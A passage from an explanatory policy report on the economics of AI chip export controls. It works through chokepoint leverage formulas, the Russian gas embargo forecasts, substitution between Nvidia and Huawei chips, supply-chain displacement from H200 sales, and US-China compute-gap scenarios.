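The share ω (omega) is the part of the firm's spending on the foreign input that goes to the supplier that cuts the firm off. The elasticity of substitution between different countries' versions of the input, σ (sigma), must be above 1 for the formula to apply. The cost is a price index, which measures how much the firm must spend to get the same usefulness from the whole basket of foreign versions. It rises even if no remaining seller raises its price, because the firm has to rely on versions that suit it less well.

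The formula follows from assuming that σ is constant. The price index raised to the power 1 − σ is then a sum with one term for each supplier, and each supplier's share of the sum equals its share of spending. Removing a supplier with 85 per cent of spending leaves 15 per cent of the sum. Raising 0.15 to the power 1/(1 − σ) gives the cost factor, (1/0.15)^(1/(σ − 1)).

| Share controlled (ω) | Cost factor if σ = 6 | If σ = 3 | If σ = 2 |
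|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.15 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 85 per cent | 1.46 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 95 per cent | 1.82 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 99 per cent | 2.51 | 10 | 100 |

With an elasticity of 6, losing a supplier with 85 per cent of the market raises the cost by 46 per cent, and losing one with 95 per cent raises it by 82 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the same losses raise the cost to 6.7 times and 20 times its old level, respectively.

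The last few percentage points of control matter most because the cost increase depends on how much supply is left. Going from 85 to 95 per cent control cuts the remaining supply by two-thirds, from 15 per cent to 5. Going from 45 to 55 per cent cuts it only from 55 per cent to 45, and with an elasticity of 6 the cost increase goes from 13 per cent to 17.

Clayton and colleagues call an input a chokepoint if one country dominates the target country's supply of it and the target has few alternatives. They argue that a rival supplier with even 10 per cent of the market can let a medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure. A buyer can therefore gain a lot of security by moving a small part of its spending to other suppliers, if it does so for the few inputs that one supplier almost completely controls.

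Small errors in the data matter most when control is close to 100 per cent. If an analyst estimates control at 95 per cent and the true figure is 97, the cost factor at an elasticity of 2 is 33 instead of 20. Estimates of China's chip supply have much larger errors than two percentage points.

### From one input to a whole economy

The full measure also allows buyers to switch to home-made products, and it takes account of how much they spend on each input. Clayton and colleagues divide the economy into finance and everything else. They assume that home products are a worse substitute for foreign ones than foreign products are for one another, so they set that elasticity at half of σ. The result is, approximately:

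loss of profits = 4 × (finance's share of spending × percentage rise in its cost + everything else's share × percentage rise in its cost)

The 4 comes from an assumption about returns to scale, under which firms keep a fifth of their revenue as profit and spend the rest on inputs.

The shares come from 2019 data on trade in goods and services and from input-output tables published by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. In the average country, finance made up 5 per cent of spending, and 17 per cent of that was foreign. Of the spending on everything else, 21 per cent was foreign. The United States supplied 22 per cent of the foreign finance and 9 per cent of the other foreign inputs, while China supplied 5 and 12 per cent. Putting these averages into the formula, with elasticities of 1.78 for finance and 6 for everything else, gives:

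| Who cuts off supply | Rise in cost of finance | Rise in cost of everything else | Profit lost through finance | Profit lost through everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| China | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Finance makes up a twentieth of the average country's spending, but it accounts for more than two-fifths of the damage the United States could do and a tenth of the damage China could do. Clayton and colleagues, who calculate the losses country by country, also find that finance is an important source of American leverage, and a larger one if allies join in, while nearly all Chinese leverage comes from manufacturing.

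This finding depends heavily on the elasticities, which come from earlier studies that disagree widely. American leverage through finance would shrink quickly if the elasticity for finance were 3 or more. One recent estimate puts the elasticity for goods as low as 2. Using that figure in the example raises the loss from American goods and other services from 1.5 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, and finance then accounts for only an eighth of the total loss.

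Russia shows how a target can reduce its dependence. After 2014 it built its own bank messaging system, and the American-led coalition's share of its imported financial services fell from about 93 per cent to 84 per cent. Russia also spent less on foreign finance overall. Clayton and colleagues estimate that these changes roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia, but they caution that the evidence is inconclusive because the OECD's tables show little decline in the coalition's share.

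Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, measure leverage in both directions. For each sector, they take the share of country B's imports that comes from country A and subtract the share of A's imports that comes from B. They then average the differences, giving more weight to sectors with low elasticities. If the weight is one divided by the elasticity, a 10-point difference in a good with an elasticity of 2 counts as much as a 30-point difference in one with an elasticity of 6.

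Their measure includes the target's ability to retaliate, which the other measure leaves out. However, it treats a rise from 85 to 95 per cent the same as a rise from 45 to 55, so it can miss chokepoints. It seems to capture something governments care about. When the imbalance between two countries grew by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, their recorded diplomatic contacts rose by 38 per cent the following year.

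### Limits for AI chips

These data barely separate AI chips from other products. The main version of the Clayton measure groups them with all other goods, and the most detailed version divides the entire economy into only 45 sectors. Suppose American firms supply 15 per cent of a country's imported electronics but 95 per cent of its imported AI chips. With an elasticity of 6, a sector-level calculation shows a cut-off raising the cost of imported electronics by 3 per cent, while a calculation for AI chips alone shows their import cost rising by 82 per cent. Clayton and colleagues would like to measure dependence for single products such as semiconductors, but at that level the trade data are noisier, the elasticities are less certain, and most countries do not report domestic output.

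Trade data also do not show which government controls a good's export. Liu and Yang say Taiwan has great leverage because of its semiconductors, but in practice the United States holds much of that leverage through the foreign direct product rule.

The 2019 figures for the American share and the importance of the input are also out of date, because they predate the first broad chip rule and most of the growth in AI spending.

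The measure also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as buyers want at the old price. This is reasonable for a small country looking for a new source of steel, but unrealistic for China and AI chips. SMIC cannot quickly double its output of advanced processors, and a shortage would push up the price of Huawei's chips, so this assumption makes the measure understate the loss.

Clayton and colleagues assume buyers have time to rearrange their purchases completely, so their figures apply to the medium run. The first few months after a cut-off could be much worse.

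Finally, the measure counts lost profits, but most of the goals of chip controls concern capability. A Chinese internet company that used slower chips to recommend videos might lose little profit, while a laboratory with the same chips might be unable to train a leading model. Conversely, if the Chinese government gave its best developer priority access to scarce chips, other companies could lose large profits while the country's most capable model was still finished on schedule.

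### The dispute over Russian gas

In 2022, economists had a rare chance to test a forecast of this kind. In *What if?*, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) asked what would happen if Germany lost its Russian gas, about 55 per cent of the gas it used. They expected other suppliers and coal-fired power stations to cover part of the gap, leaving Germany 30 per cent short.

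The elasticity in their study, unlike σ in the formula above, measures how readily firms can replace gas, from any country, with other inputs such as oil, labour or machinery. This is much harder than replacing Russian gas with Norwegian gas, so the elasticity is far below 1. Earlier studies found an average of 0.18 for gas within a year and 0.68 over longer periods. To be cautious, Bachmann and colleagues assumed 0.1.

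Their simple model treats the German economy as a single firm that spends 1 per cent of its costs on gas. The table shows the results of the model's formula for three sizes of cut.

| Cut in gas use | Lost output if elasticity = 0 | If 0.05 | If 0.1 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 30 per cent | 30% | 11% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 50 per cent | 50% | 36% | 18% | 0.7% |

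With an elasticity of zero, every product needs a fixed amount of gas, so a fifth less gas means a fifth less output. Because gas is such a small part of costs, an elasticity of only 0.05 reduces that loss to 2.7 per cent. In a larger model, with 40 countries and 30 industries buying from one another, the losses were only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. From these results, Bachmann and colleagues predicted that a complete stop would cost between 0.5 and 3 per cent of GDP.

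Many people disagreed with these estimates. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on such models. Geerolf (2023) argued in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo* that the estimates were strongly biased towards small losses.

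The table shows why critics could dispute the choice of elasticity. With a 30 per cent cut, lowering the elasticity from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the loss from 2.3 to 11 per cent, close to the critics' highest figures. No study could measure the elasticity precisely enough to distinguish between these two values for a shock of this size.

Bachmann and colleagues partly addressed this by checking what a low elasticity implied for prices. If firms could hardly replace gas, they would bid up the price of what remained until spending on gas took up an implausibly large share of the economy. The loss is roughly the fall in imports, measured in logarithms, multiplied by the average of gas's share of national spending before and after. A 30 per cent fall is about 0.36 in logarithms, so if the share rises from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent, an average of 3 per cent, the loss is about 1 per cent. For the loss to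 reach 11 per cent, the share would have to rise to about 60 per cent.

Germany decided against an embargo, but Russia reduced its deliveries in June 2022 and stopped direct supplies at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) describes what followed. From July to the following March, Germany used 20 per cent less gas than in earlier years, with industry using 26 per cent less and households 17 per cent less. GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Spending on gas rose from about 1 per cent of national spending to about 4 per cent, almost exactly the increase in the rough calculation.

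Output in Germany's energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20 per cent, but the rest of industry was hardly affected. Many German firms replaced products that take a lot of gas to make with imports. BASF, for example, could make ammonia in the United States and ship it to Germany. An economy can therefore find substitutes even when an individual factory cannot replace gas. Moll and colleagues suggest that executives who said substitution was impossible were often right about their own plants but wrong to apply this to the whole country. They add that companies that had committed heavily to Russian gas also had a reason to exaggerate.

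Moll and Schularick helped write the original forecast, so they were evaluating their own work. The outcome rules out a collapse of 12 per cent, but it cannot show whether the cost was 1 or 3 per cent, because nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas. GDP also leaves out part of the cost, since expensive imports make people poorer even when output does not fall. German workers had their largest fall in real wages since 1950, although gas was only one of the causes.

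Germany also imported extra gas from other countries, equal to a third of its normal use, so it did not have to absorb the full loss of Russian gas. In a comment published with the study by Moll and colleagues, the economist James Hamilton points out that Germany also passed on much less gas to its neighbours, which spread the adjustment across Europe. He adds that all workers and machines stay in use by assumption in the simple model, so it cannot produce an ordinary recession.

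Critics also said that Germany coped because it kept receiving Russian gas for five months after the date on which some economists had wanted an embargo. Moll and colleagues calculate that, without those deliveries, German gas stores would still have been about 25 per cent full at the end of the winter, instead of 65 per cent.

### Do the lessons apply to chips?

The difference between a very low elasticity and zero matters for chips too. Even if a particular training program cannot run on Huawei's chips this month, Chinese AI output will not necessarily fall by the same percentage as Nvidia's deliveries. A company can move other work to Huawei's chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training, or rent compute abroad, much as German firms imported ammonia in place of gas. Nobody stopped Germany from buying American ammonia, but the American rule of November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies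 from renting compute abroad.

The reassuring German figures are for a cut of about a fifth, so they do not apply to chip controls, which aim at much deeper cuts in the most advanced products. In the table above, a cut of 50 per cent does severe damage at any elasticity of 0.1 or less. Switching suppliers is also harder for chips than for gas, because a developer who changes from Nvidia to Huawei has to rewrite and retest software, while Norwegian gas burns in the same boilers as Russian gas.

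The losses also change differently over time. Gas is used up when it is burned, so a cut-off does harm as soon as stocks run out, and the harm shrinks as firms adapt. A chip ban does little harm at first because installed chips keep running, but Chinese developers may fall further behind as developers elsewhere buy newer ones. Whether that gap eventually narrows depends on how fast the Chinese chip industry grows. Measuring the loss six months after supplies stop could therefore overstate the lasting harm for gas and understate it for chips.

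### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

To apply the cost formula to China, an analyst needs the share of its compute that depends on American designs and the elasticity of substitution between those chips and Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's central estimates put the share at roughly 68 per cent, if nearly all the imported, smuggled and rented chips are American designs. Chinese-made chips are the other 32 per cent. If China lost all the American chips, the cost of compute would rise as follows.

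| Elasticity between American and Chinese chips | Cost of compute |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 times as high |
| 3 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 3.1 times |
| 1.5 | 9.9 times |

The calculation uses shares of computing power where the formula calls for shares of spending. It also assumes that Chinese factories can supply any number of chips at the old price, and that China loses chips it already has. Even so, the range shows that the elasticity matters more than any likely error in the share. At an elasticity of 3, increasing the share from 60 to 75 per cent raises the cost factor only from 1.6 to 2.

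Outsiders do not know this elasticity. One way to estimate it would be to observe what happens to prices when a rule suddenly changes the supply of one kind of chip. Nvidia's halt in licensed sales, which it disclosed in November 2026, is a possible case. The elasticity is approximately:

σ = change in the logarithm of the ratio of Nvidia to Huawei chips in use ÷ change in the logarithm of their relative rental price (ignoring the minus sign)

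If the ratio falls by half and Nvidia chips become 26 per cent more expensive to rent relative to Huawei's, the elasticity is 0.69 / 0.23, or 3. If the relative price doubles for the same fall in the ratio, the elasticity is only 1, because customers will pay far more to avoid switching. Rental prices suit this test better than purchase prices, which also depend on how long buyers expect a chip to stay useful.

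Three things could make the test unreliable. The ratio of chips in use changes slowly, because old chips keep running. Huawei may release a better chip in the same months, which would make Nvidia's chips look easier to replace than they were. The Chinese government also discourages companies from buying American chips, and a company that obeys may look as if it has found a good substitute. An analyst could partly avoid the effect of this pressure by studying Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, if Beijing interferes less with those choices.

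Engineers can provide other evidence by running the same job on Nvidia and Huawei chips and comparing the cost. If a job costs $100 on Nvidia's chips and $160 on Huawei's, the Huawei chips are a usable but expensive substitute for that job. A single comparison could be very misleading, because training a large model and using it to write answers place different demands on a chip. The analyst would need to compare many jobs and weight each by how much computing it takes.

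The evidence so far is indirect. Huawei's less mature software and weaker networking suggest that substitution is difficult for large training runs. Some buyers pay smugglers several times the normal price for Nvidia chips, which suggests that substitution is difficult for them, at least. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips already supply about a third of the compute, so they must be good enough for a lot of work. This evidence is not enough to choose between an elasticity of 2 and one of 6.

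Counting chips in H100 equivalents (H100e) assumes an infinite elasticity of substitution between Huawei and Nvidia chips. Valuing a Huawei chip at 0.4 H100e, for example, treats 2.5 Huawei chips as a perfect replacement for one H100. If that were true, the only limit on replacing Nvidia chips would be how many chips Huawei could make. With a lower elasticity, each additional Huawei chip becomes less useful as Nvidia chips grow scarce, and a forecast based on H100e alone would understate what China loses.

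## Tracing a restriction through the supply chain

An elasticity between Nvidia and Huawei chips helps to show what a shortage costs the companies that buy chips, but most users of AI don't buy chips themselves. A bank, for example, may pay a software company that rents computing from a cloud company, which owns the chips. Economists use input-output analysis to estimate how a chip shortage affects indirect users like the bank. They look for the bottleneck input, the scarcest of the things a chipmaker needs, to judge whether making chips for China leaves fewer for American buyers. Input-output analysis suits questions about a whole economy over a year or more, and bottleneck analysis those about one product over the next few quarters, when factories have little room to expand.

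### A small input-output table

This input-output table describes an invented country that imports all its chips and has two industries, cloud computing and software. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Seller | To cloud companies | To software companies | To final customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chipmakers | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Cloud companies | 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
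| Software companies | 10 | 0 | 190 | 200 |
| Wages and profits | 50 | 150 | | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 250 | |

Software companies spend only 5 cents of each dollar of revenue on chips. But they spend another 20 cents on cloud services, which also depend on chips, and cloud companies in turn buy software. If c is the value of the chips behind a dollar of cloud services, and s the value behind a dollar of software, then:

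c = 0.40 + 0.10 × s

s = 0.05 + 0.20 × c

Putting the second equation into the first gives 0.98 × c = 0.405, so c is about 0.41 and s about 0.13. A dollar of software therefore depends on about 13 cents of chips, more than two and a half times the direct figure. Real tables have dozens of industries, so analysts use a computer, but the calculation is the same.

Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) used international tables in this way in *Hidden Exposure*. They found that the United States relies much more on foreign suppliers, and on Chinese ones in particular, than ordinary trade data suggest, because goods from other countries contain Chinese parts.

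The same numbers can be used to trace how a price rise spreads. The US International Trade Commission estimated that a major disruption of the chip trade with Taiwan would raise American prices for logic chips by 59 per cent (cited by the technology policy think tank ITIF, 2025). If chip prices rose that much in the invented country and every company passed on its costs, cloud services would cost 24 per cent more and software 8 per cent more. Counting only direct purchases of chips would give a rise of 3 per cent for software.

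### Who goes short

Suppose an export control cuts the country's chip imports by 30 per cent, from $50 billion to $35 billion. The standard method assumes fixed proportions, so each dollar of cloud services needs 40 cents of chips, whatever the chips cost. The damage then depends on which customers go without chips.

| Who goes short | Fall in cloud output | Fall in software output | Lost wages and profits |
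|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 30% | 30% | $60 billion |
| Only final buyers of cloud services | 37% | 2% | $21 billion |
| Only final buyers of software | 23% | 58% | $98 billion |

Final sales of software support far more wages and profits per chip than final sales of cloud services do. If chips went to the highest bidder, the loss would probably be close to $21 billion. It could be much larger if long contracts or government orders kept chips in less valuable work. An input-output table does not show who would get the scarce chips, so the analyst has to choose a rule for allocating them.

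The example also assumes that companies use up their chips within the year. If chips last five years and a company has been buying the same number every year, a 30 per cent cut in purchases reduces its stock by only 6 per cent in the first year. Official tables treat a server as an investment, because it lasts more than a year, and record it under final purchases instead of among the cloud company's inputs. They therefore miss the link between AI chips and cloud services unless the analyst adds separate data on who invests in what.

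### Large shocks and limited substitution

Fixed proportions give the highest loss for a given way of sharing the shortage. A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 gives a much lower figure. For a small shock in an efficient economy, the percentage loss of output is roughly the input's share of spending multiplied by the percentage cut. Chips are worth 20 per cent of final sales in the example, so a 30 per cent cut would reduce those sales by 6 per cent, or $15 billion, which equals the value of the missing chips.

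David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 how to handle the cases in between. In their approach, which underlies the forecasts for German gas, each further cut in an input does more harm than the last because the input's share of spending rises. Accounting for this almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. The next table applies the idea to the invented country, treating its two industries as one firm.

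| Cut in chips | Hulten's rule | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.2 | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ($5 billion) | $5 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | $25 billion |
| 30% ($15 billion) | $15 billion | $20 billion | $29 billion | $75 billion |
| 60% ($30 billion) | $30 billion | $58 billion | $104 billion | $150 billion |

For a 10 per cent cut, any elasticity of 0.2 or more gives nearly the same answer as Hulten's rule, while assuming fixed proportions overstates the loss about fourfold. For a 60 per cent cut, Hulten's rule is badly wrong instead. An analyst can therefore use simple spending shares to assess a small change in a licensing rule, but not a ban.

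A model that treats the economy as one firm can't show where substitution happens. A cloud company may have no substitute for its chips, while the bank at the end of the chain can go back to having staff read loan applications. Baqaee and Farhi's full model gives each industry its own elasticity of substitution and accounts for whether workers and equipment can move between industries. Bottlenecks do less damage if later users have alternatives. For AI services, these elasticities are mostly guesses. The main objection to Hwang's proposal for input-output models of compute is the lack of data on who rents which chips.

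### Is China more exposed than the United States?

In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate by Daniel Carey that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Carey traced chips through input-output tables and modelled a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains. If Taiwan's factories were lost, Chinese and American buyers would compete for chips made in the rest of the world. In a decoupling, each side would keep its own suppliers but lose access to the other's.

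The direction of the result is plausible, since China assembles much of the world's electronics and a shortage of even cheap chips would stop many of its factories. Bloomberg Economics also expects China to suffer more. It estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cut first-year output by 11 per cent in China and 6.6 per cent in the United States, a ratio of 1.7 (Insurance Journal, 2026). This is only a loose check, because the war estimate includes lost trade and financial panic as well as lost chips.

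Analysts can combine an input-output table with a model that allows adjustment. According to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, Bloomberg's economists used input-output data for the direct disruption, then a model of world trade in which prices and purchases respond. They said a key uncertainty was how far other factories could replace Taiwan's chips.

A ratio such as 2.7 is more reliable than the estimate of either country's loss alone, because an error that affects both countries equally cancels out. But three problems with the underlying statistics would not cancel out.

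The tables are coarse and out of date, which also limits the measures of dependence. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD working paper, uses newer data that separate chips from other electronics, but these data still group Nvidia processors with the semiconductors used in washing machines.

*How Much Domestic Value Added Is at Risk From Sino-US Trade Tensions?* (Yan, 2026) had to rely on OECD tables that ended in 2022. Because most of the world's AI chips have gone to the United States, those tables probably understate how much the American economy now depends on the chips.

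Finally, Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* argues that American GDP leaves out most of the value Nvidia adds, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made abroad. A calculation based on national accounts would therefore understate how much Americans would be hurt by losing that value, which would push the ratio up.

A country's economy as a whole can also be more or less exposed than its AI industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* stresses that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwanese suppliers. China makes about a third of its compute itself, according to ChinaTalk, while nearly all leading American AI chips come from TSMC. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore harm China's economy more than America's, yet slow American AI companies more than Chinese ones. The figure of 2.7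 helps in judging which country could better bear a general break in the chip trade, but it does not show how much AI capability China would lose from a control on Nvidia's best chips.

An input's share of spending is also a poor guide to whether production can continue without it. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that just over 5 per cent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers originates in China. Under Hulten's rule, losing all of it would do only modest harm, but chipmaking could stop if a few of those materials have no other source. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) therefore recommends that chipmakers approve second suppliers before they need them, which raises the elasticity of substitution for the inputs that matter most.

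### Finding the bottleneck

When a product needs several inputs in fixed amounts, the scarcest one sets the number a factory can make. For an AI chip:

output = the smallest of (wafers available ÷ wafers per chip), (memory stacks available ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity ÷ packaging per chip)

Suppose suppliers have enough wafers for 1.2 million chips, packaging for 1 million and memory for 800,000. They can make only 800,000 chips, and more wafers would not raise output. With 50% more memory, they would have enough memory for 1.2 million chips, but output would rise only to 1 million because packaging would become the bottleneck.

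To apply this to real chips, an analyst needs to know how much of each input every design uses. Epoch AI has estimated these amounts for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It counts inputs in the quarter when factories used them, which is earlier than the quarter when the finished chips appear in sales. Epoch suggests using the data to test whether exports meet the January 2026 rule's condition that they must not take capacity from American users.

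### Do H200s for China displace American chips?

The most detailed attempt to apply that condition is *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published in March 2026. It treats chips that Nvidia already had in stock separately from chips it would have to make.

For existing stock, IFP found only weak evidence of displacement. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to newer chips. But the H200s already in data centres were fully booked, and their typical rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. Some American companies might have bought more at a lower price. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, while online prices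 in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000 and some large customers paid as little as $17,000.

IFP counts an export from stock as displacement if even one American customer would have bought the chip at the price offered to China. This is a reasonable reading of a rule that forbids delays to American orders, but it does not measure how many chips Americans lose. If Nvidia exported 100,000 chips and Americans would have bought 5,000 of them, they would lose 5,000 chips.

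New production displaces American chips if three conditions hold:

- chips for China and chips for American customers need at least one of the same inputs;
- that input is scarce;
- suppliers would otherwise have used it for American customers.

The H200 and the B200 both use stacks of eight memory dies of the same generation, so a stack that goes into an H200 is not available for a B200. Other chips use different parts but compete for the same factory equipment. TSMC's advanced production processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, and two of the three big memory makers use the same process for the H200's memory as for the next generation. Competition for equipment takes longer to have an effect, because suppliers plan their production many months ahead.

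The evidence of scarcity is strongest for memory. All three makers had sold their 2026 output in advance, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for wafers was three times capacity, but he meant the 3-nanometre process, and the H200 uses an older one. H200 production could still slow the conversion of older lines to 3 nanometres. TSMC's packaging was oversubscribed until at least mid-2026, but IFP notes that another firm, Amkor, was packaging most of the H200s for China, which would have relieved some pressure on TSMC.

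Nvidia's behaviour supports the third condition. It had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped because Beijing had not approved the imports. It then moved the capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, which was in very high demand in America. Later that month Nvidia said it was restarting H200 production.

IFP's arithmetic assumes that memory supply cannot expand at all. An H200 uses six stacks and a B200 uses eight, so each H200 takes the memory for 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200. Making 100,000 H200s could therefore delay 75,000 B200s. In trillions of 8-bit operations a second:

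compute lost per H200 = 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375

compute exported per H200 = 1,979

The loss is 1.7 times the compute exported. IFP describes its results as the maximum possible trade-off. To get its licences, Nvidia had to certify that there would be no trade-off, but its supporting data are confidential.

### How well the figure of 1.7 holds up

The ratio of compute lost to compute exported depends on which input is scarce. A B200 contains two large pieces of silicon and an H200 contains one of similar size. If wafers rather than memory were the bottleneck, 100,000 H200s would displace only 50,000 B200s, and the loss would be 1.1 times the compute exported. The ratio also depends on what the chips are used for, because some tasks, such as generating answers, depend heavily on memory speed. When memory is the bottleneck, each H200 displaces three-quarters of a B200. That share of a B200 provides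 6 terabytes a second and an H200 provides 4.8, so for generating answers the loss is 1.25 times what China gains.

IFP's ratios are higher for some other chips, at nearly 2 for Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI355X and close to 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. These figures compare numbers of stacks, but the three chips use stacks of twelve memory dies and the H200 uses stacks of eight, so the finished stacks are not interchangeable. If the scarce input is the dies, those in one H200 would make only two-thirds as many twelve-die stacks, and the ratios would fall to about 1.3 and 1.7.

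Some of the displaced chips would have gone to customers in other countries. IFP estimates that about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If the same share of the displaced B200s would have gone there, the American loss would be 1.3 times the compute exported, and customers elsewhere would bear the rest. If Nvidia instead outbid other companies for extra capacity, part of the loss might fall on Apple, reducing Americans' supply of phones rather than AI compute.

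Memory suppliers may also produce more in response to the extra orders. At IFP's ratio, the United States loses as much compute as China gains when 59 per cent of the memory would otherwise have gone into B200s for American users. If suppliers met 30 per cent of the extra demand by making more memory, and 75 per cent of the remaining memory would have served American users, that share would be 0.7 × 0.75, or about 53 per cent. The United States would then lose slightly less compute than China gained.

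The supply of high-bandwidth memory had limited room to grow in 2026. Samsung planned to raise its capacity by nearly half by the end of the year, but it has only about a fifth of the market, so this would add about 10 per cent to the total, mainly for newer chips than the H200. New factories at SK Hynix and Micron were not due to reach mass production before 2027. In May 2026 Liberty Street Economics was still reporting that the AI investment boom was causing prices for high-tech goods to surge. Displacement will end only when memory, wafers and packaging are all plentiful, so it may continue after the new memory factories open if wafers or packaging become the bottleneck, as in the invented example.

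Time makes a bigger difference than any of these adjustments. IFP says the B200s would be delayed, not cancelled. Suppose suppliers deliver the missing chips after a one-year shortage. American customers lose the use of 75,000 B200s, or about 170,000 H100 equivalents, for that year. China keeps its 100,000 H200s for perhaps five years, which is equivalent to using 500,000 for one year. On this count, China gains about three times as much as the United States loses. The American loss would be larger only if the shortage lasted about three years or more. This weakens the case for restricting sales to keep chips at home, but not the case for restricting them to deny China computing power.

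The calculation does not apply to H200s that already exist, because Nvidia has used the memory in them. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, estimated at roughly 80,000 H200s, were far smaller than its stock in March. IFP recommends that officials also check whether the 250,000 chips made in early 2026 took capacity from American customers, which the chips probably did. But refusing to license those chips now would not produce any more B200s. It could only discourage Nvidia from making more H200s for China while memory is scarce.

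## From fewer chips to less capable AI

Keeping 100,000 H200s out of China improves American security only if it changes what Chinese companies can do with AI. To gauge that change, analysts usually estimate how many times more compute the leading country has than the restricted country, and then convert that ratio into months of delay.

### Scenarios of the compute gap

The best-known scenarios are in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published on 7 December, the day before President Trump said he would allow H200 sales. The paper estimates how many times more compute the United States would get than China from chips made in 2026.

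| Scenario | American advantage, 8-bit arithmetic | American advantage, 4-bit where possible |
|---|---|---|
| No US exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, most favourable case for the US | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, least favourable case | 1.3 times (1.2 in IFP's summary) | 2.1 times |

The columns differ because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while Huawei's chips and Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H200, cannot. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. The top Blackwell chip, the B300, performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8 bits. IFP assumes that about 70 per cent of new American compute could use the 4-bit format. If all of that share did, effective American compute would be 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.4 times as large, which roughly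 explains the increase from 21 to 49. In late 2025 IFP had no evidence that developers were using the format at scale, and it expected the real advantage to lie between the two columns.

The range for H200 sales depends mainly on how much China would buy. IFP assumes that Chinese companies would spend as much as they would have spent on Blackwells but get 70 per cent of the compute, because H200 clusters cost about 50 per cent more for the same training performance. It also adds as much as $15 billion in Chinese subsidies, and in some scenarios production for China displaces American orders. The "no exports" row depends on how many chips China can make itself. IFP puts Chinese output at 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026 and assumes that imported H200s would not replace any of it.

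*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, considers what would happen if Nvidia and AMD sold as much as the January 2026 rule allowed. It puts the cap at about 890,000 chips, which it estimates would raise China's processing power by more than 250 per cent over the baseline projected for 2026. That baseline must be below about 360,000 H100e (890,000 ÷ 2.5 = 356,000). ChinaTalk's central estimate of the compute China can already use, including smuggled and rented chips, is 2.8 million H100e, which another 890,000 would increase by only about a third. IAPS presumably counts a single year's new supply, which is reasonable, but Chinese developers can also use chips that arrived in earlier years.

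Sales on this scale did not happen. IFP thought Chinese companies would buy many H200s because Beijing had not restricted them, and IAPS expected sales of hundreds of thousands. Beijing then held its companies back, and licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 were only about 80,000 chips. The "no smuggling" scenario did not happen either, and smuggling probably brought in several times as much compute in 2026 as licensed sales did.

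The actual ratio is therefore well below 21. Epoch AI puts the United States' share of the world's compute accumulated since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, a ratio of about 7. Adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to China's total lowers the ratio to about 5. (If the world had about 20 million H100e, the American share was 14.4 million, and 14.4 ÷ 2.8 = 5.1.) These ratios compare everything accumulated since 2022, while IFP's compare one year's production. If new production split 21 to 1 for several years, the accumulated ratio would climb towards 21.

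### A formula for the delay

Better algorithms can make up for missing chips. If a new method trains the same model with a sixth of the operations, each chip does the work of six. Analysts use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

Suppose the leader's effective compute starts at E and grows g-fold a year, and the follower has the same algorithms but 1/R of the compute. After t years:

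leader's effective compute = E × g^t

follower's effective compute = E × g^t ÷ R

The follower trails by L years if it has now what the leader had L years ago, so g^t ÷ R = g^(t − L). Cancelling g^t leaves g^L = R, and taking logarithms gives:

L = ln R ÷ ln g

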